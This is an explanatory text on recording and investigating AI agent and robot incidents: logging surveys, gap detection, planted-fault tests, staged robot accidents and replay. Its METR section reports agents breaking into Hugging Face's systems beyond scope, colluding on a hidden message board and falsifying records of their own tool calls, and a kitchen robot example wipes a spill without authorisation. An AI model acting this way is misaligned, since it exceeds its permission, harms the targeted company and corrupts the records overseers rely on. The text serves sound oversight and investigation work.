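Wang and colleagues' November 2026 survey of 90 studies of agent logs gives good reason to expect problems. It compares 16 logging designs on ten yes-or-no criteria, which cover where each design records, what it keeps, and whether it captures data from inside the agent's software or at an outer boundary. Most designs keep inputs, results, timing and the context of each action. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. Coverage of messages between agents is also patchy, and only a few designs record both inside the software and at its boundary.

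Software normally produces timings and results as it runs, but it exposes reasoning and permissions only if someone decides it should. Otherwise, an analyst can only infer them later. The comparison covers what published papers describe, so a "yes" for permissions doesn't mean an investigator has ever used the field successfully.

More detail doesn't make up for such omissions, because the evidence needed depends on the question. For example, recording a robot's joint positions a thousand times a second won't show whether anyone authorised the kitchen robot to clean.

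A common format also doesn't guarantee that terms have the same meaning. For example, two robots might both write "status: success" after putting a cup away, but one writes it when the gripper opens and the other when a camera confirms that the cup is in the rack. A program that compares their success rates will run without an error and produce a meaningless result. The survey proposes agreed definitions for basic terms, with version numbers, so that such mismatches are visible.

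### Checking for gaps

The simplest test is to have every source number its messages, then check the recording for gaps. If it contains camera messages 5,001, 5,002 and 5,004, message 5,003 is missing. The camera's software has to assign the numbers, because a recorder that numbers whatever arrives will always produce an unbroken sequence. Each restart also needs its own identifier, or a counter that returns to 1 will look like a gap or a set of duplicates.

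Sequence numbers can't reveal a loss at the end of a recording. If the last camera message is number 5,004, the camera may have stopped there or the connection may have failed. A heartbeat, which is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals, helps to separate these cases if it includes the latest sequence number:

- If the heartbeat gives 5,030 and the recording stops at 5,004, the recorder lost 26 messages.
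- If heartbeats continue and the number stays at 5,004, the camera's software was running but sent no images.
- If the heartbeats stop too, the camera, its software or the connection failed.

A frozen camera can pass both checks by sending the same image over and over, each with a new number, so the heartbeat should also give the age of the last fresh reading. A complete recording doesn't prove that the robot received the same messages, since the recorder and the robot can lose different ones.

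Neither check detects an event that no component reported. To estimate the number of such events, an analyst can draw a random sample of events from an independent source and look for each one in the record. For the kitchen robot, the analyst could pick 100 movements at random from the motor controller's own log and try to trace each to a sub-task.

### Planting known faults

A record without gaps may still lack the fields needed to identify a fault. To test this, one person introduces a fault into a run, and another, who doesn't know what the fault is, tries to identify it from the record alone. The table lists some faults an engineer could plant in the kitchen robot.

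| Planted fault | Evidence that should expose it | Record that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Old note about the cup ranked above a newer one | Search results with ages, and the text placed in the prompt | The search query alone |
| Head camera tilted by 2 degrees | Calibration in use, compared with a fresh measurement | Joint angles and commands |
| Images delayed by 200 milliseconds | Measurement time and arrival time of each image | Arrival times alone |
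| Harness changes "light grip" to "firm grip" | Both versions of the arguments | The model's request alone |
| Operator steers the arm for five seconds | Source of control for each command | Joint angles |

The test should include some runs without faults, because an investigator who expects a fault may report one that isn't there. It also needs a fair number of planted faults, because even identifying all 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

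When the investigator misses a fault, the tester should reveal it and ask for the entries that prove it. If the investigator can now find them, the evidence was recorded but hard to notice, and a better search tool may help. If the investigator still can't, the record needs another field.

The same exercise can show which fields are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues suggest withholding one type of record at a time to learn which evidence is essential, which matters only in some cases and which is redundant. Each trial needs a new investigator, since anyone who has seen the full record already knows the answer. Teams should be cautious about deleting a field on this basis, because the test covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

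### Mock accidents with robots

The RoboTIPS project, which drafted the ethical black box, has tested the recorder by staging accidents and having strangers investigate them. In February 2024, it staged an exoskeleton accident in a room at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory fitted out as a warehouse. Improvising their lines, volunteers played a worker called Paul, who wore the powered suit, his colleague Mike, two managers, a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plan, for his own safety, so the others were seeing events for the first time.

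In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and starts lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he later says the suit stopped him from raising his hands. Two volunteer investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only the type of robot involved. They inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed the witnesses, and then examined the recorder's data.

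Winfield and colleagues report that the investigators were much more confident about one of the two falls than the other. When Paul fell, every recorded value dropped to zero, which the investigators took as clear evidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the project team had deliberately disconnected it.

The data alone may be less conclusive than that suggests. The values included the temperature of each elbow, which can't fall to zero in a second, so the zeros must mean readings had stopped. A broken Bluetooth connection between the suit and the laptop could also have produced them, if the laptop's software wrote zeros for missing values. A heartbeat signal from the suit and a separate code for "no reading" would help avoid this ambiguity. The log also did not record quite the accident that the witnesses described, because the team, for safety, cut the power when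 Paul was not moving a box.

The investigators couldn't establish why Mike fell. The data showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him. But they couldn't be confident, because an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from receiving any data from the muscle sensors. Readings taken once a second could also miss most of a quick shove. Among other things, the investigators recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

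Witnesses had to supply almost everything about the people involved. The recorder held nothing about the argument, the manager's advice or the missing supervisor, and those facts led to two of the four recommendations, which were to keep co-workers at a safe distance and to make a manager's order to stop work binding. But neither man's account could settle whether there had been a push.

An earlier exercise had a more straightforward result. RoboTIPS (2022) staged an accident involving five volunteers and Pepper, a humanoid robot acting as a care robot. Two experts, one in accident investigation and one in robot safety, correctly worked out the robot's role in the accident from the scene, the witnesses and the data logs. The announcement doesn't separate the logs' contribution from the witnesses'. A team running its own exercise could measure what the logs add by letting two groups of investigators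 interview the witnesses and giving only one group the logs.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends organising the evidence with why-because analysis. Investigators draw a graph that links each event to its causes, and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but did not. In an invented example, an elderly woman called Rose falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's log contains repeated requests for help with a lost connection but no entry for her fall.

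Missing events of this kind are easy to overlook because a log lists only what occurred. To spot them, an investigator needs a list of what the system was supposed to do, so the record should include all the rules and alarms in force, not only those that fired.

### METR's investigation of a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an unusually candid account of trying to reconstruct what happened from records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

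They worked from two main sources. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. OpenAI researchers also answered questions.

**Completeness.** At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three, though OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts, though detailed, held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

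For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every agent transcript that mentioned the board during the period. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set. METR concludes that its transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of that size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

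The fuller set changed both the findings and the confidence in them. With it, the investigators could work out the order of the agents' large joint projects and learned that some agents had falsified records of their own tool calls.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators searched for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. If an agent learned that it was 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, step 60 would be placed at 10:10. These estimates are less accurate when one step takes much longer than the others. When checked against known times, including 20 that OpenAI retrieved, they were quite accurate in most cases. A timestamp on every action would have made the estimation unnecessary.

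The records showed that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Investigators could also identify the two models behind nearly all the agents, reconstruct the sequence of key events, and show that agents often recognised in their reasoning that their actions were out of scope. This last finding relies on declared signals, though an agent's admission that it acted out of scope is stronger evidence than an excuse would be.

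More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The ones the investigators found were small tests and obvious to a reader, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. OpenAI had erased all messages from before 6 July when it replaced that system in response to an earlier security problem, which shows that repairing a system before copying its records can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

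Resets of the agents' working environments had also removed small parts of many transcripts. One reset erased an agent's record of writing two of the sampled messages. When the agent later found the messages, it reasoned that it did not remember sending them. The board still had the messages, which is a good reason to keep two independent records.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, and invented differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. METR says it would not necessarily have noticed if its analysis agents had lied.

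The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't rerun it to test a suspected cause. How training produced the behaviour was outside their agreed scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Even perfect transcripts of the incident wouldn't be enough to trace the cause to training, because the evidence would be in the model's training records.

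### Replaying a run

Replay can mean playing back the stored replies or asking the model for new ones, and the two test different things.

**Playing back stored replies.** The harness runs again, but it receives the recorded model replies and tool results instead of live ones. Since a harness is ordinary software, it should build exactly the same prompts as before. If it doesn't, something that influenced the run is missing from the record. For example, if the kitchen robot's harness puts the current time in each prompt, the first prompt will differ when the run is played back a day later, and the engineer learns that the record needs the clock readings. Playback often reveals that random numbers and the order in which parallel results arrived are missing too. No tools run during playback, so it can't resend an email or repeat a refund.

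**Asking the model again.** A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. Storing the random seed helps on a machine the engineer controls. Always choosing the most likely token removes the random choice, but the text may still differ because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes several customers' requests together may change that order between runs.

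These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, a run of 10,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of matching at every token.

An analyst learns more from repeated replays than from a single one. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating interventions to test causes, and reporting how reproducible the outcome was and what the extra runs cost. They note that irreversible actions and outside services can make such tests impossible. If a web page has changed since the run, the analyst has to supply the stored copy.

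**Repeating a physical scene.** A robot can send the same commands to its motors, but the cup will be a few millimetres from where it was, the battery will hold a different charge, and the water on the counter will have dried. Contact magnifies these differences. For example, a fingertip that lands slightly lower may tip the cup instead of gripping it. Replaying only the commands also prevents the policy from reacting to what the cameras show. The table shows how closely each kind of replay can match the original run in practice.

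| What runs again | What to store | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, with stored replies | Every model reply, tool result, clock reading and random number | Identical prompts |
| Language model on the team's own machine | Exact tokens, model file, settings, seed, software and hardware versions | Often identical text |
| Language model from an online service | Exact request, model version, settings | A similar spread of answers over many runs |
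| Robot policy, given stored observations | Original images, joint readings, noise sample, policy's memory | Nearly identical commands |
| Physical grasp | Commands, calibration, and the object's position, weight and surface | A similar rate of success over many attempts |

The comparison should be as strict as the question requires. Two runs may differ in wording but make the same tool calls, or make different calls but leave the kitchen in the same state. An investigator studying a decision should find the first point where the agent acted differently, and ignore harmless differences in wording before it.

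### Three questions about the kitchen robot

Suppose an investigator who never saw the errand receives the robot's full record. The sequence numbers have no gaps, and the language model issued the command to wipe.

**Why did the robot go to the shelf?** The memory record is enough to answer this, whereas video and joint data would only have shown the robot driving to an empty shelf. The search returned two notes about the cup, and the harness put only the older one, which named the shelf, in the prompt. The reruns described earlier confirm that this note shaped the plan. The fault is that the search doesn't account for the notes' age. An engineer can confirm the repair by adding the newer note to the prompt and counting the plans that start at the counter.

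**Why did the cup slip?** Most of the evidence comes from the movement record. The corrected timestamps show that the cup slipped before the policy opened the gripper. The joint forces show no jolt, so a collision is unlikely. The fingers pressed as lightly as the language model's instruction specified, and the harness had passed that instruction on unchanged.

The remaining explanations are that the grip was too light for any cup or that the cup was wet. The cup had been standing beside the sink, so it could have been wet, but a thin film of water may not show up in an image. The investigator could repeat the grasp with the same force on 20 dry cups and 20 wet ones. If 3 dry cups and 16 wet ones slipped, the grip was usually firm enough for a dry cup, and water was the likelier cause. The resident may also remember rinsing the cup. The answer would still be only probable, because nobody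 can test the cup's surface as it was that afternoon.

**Why did the robot wipe the spill?** The record partly answers this. A planning call came just before the wiping, so the policy was not the source. The full prompt for that call contains no request to clean, either from a person or in a memory note. The investigator should also check the audio, since a speech recogniser can miss a command or get it wrong. Winfield and colleagues advise storing both the raw sound and the recognised text where possible. Video from before the first grasp shows that the counter was already wet, so the robot was not cleaning up a spill from a cup it had dropped.

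Reruns can then identify the trigger. Suppose the planner orders wiping in 22 of 30 reruns with the original image, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator edits out the spill. The spill prompted the wiping, and the record contains no authorisation for it.

It is still unclear why the model treated a wet counter as a reason to interrupt an errand. Its stated reason, "Counter is wet", identifies the trigger but doesn't explain why it mattered more than the cup. Further reruns with a smaller spill or a more urgent errand could show when the robot is likely to do it again, which may be all the resident needs to know. Finding out where the tendency came from would require records of how the model was trained, which the robot's record doesn't contain.
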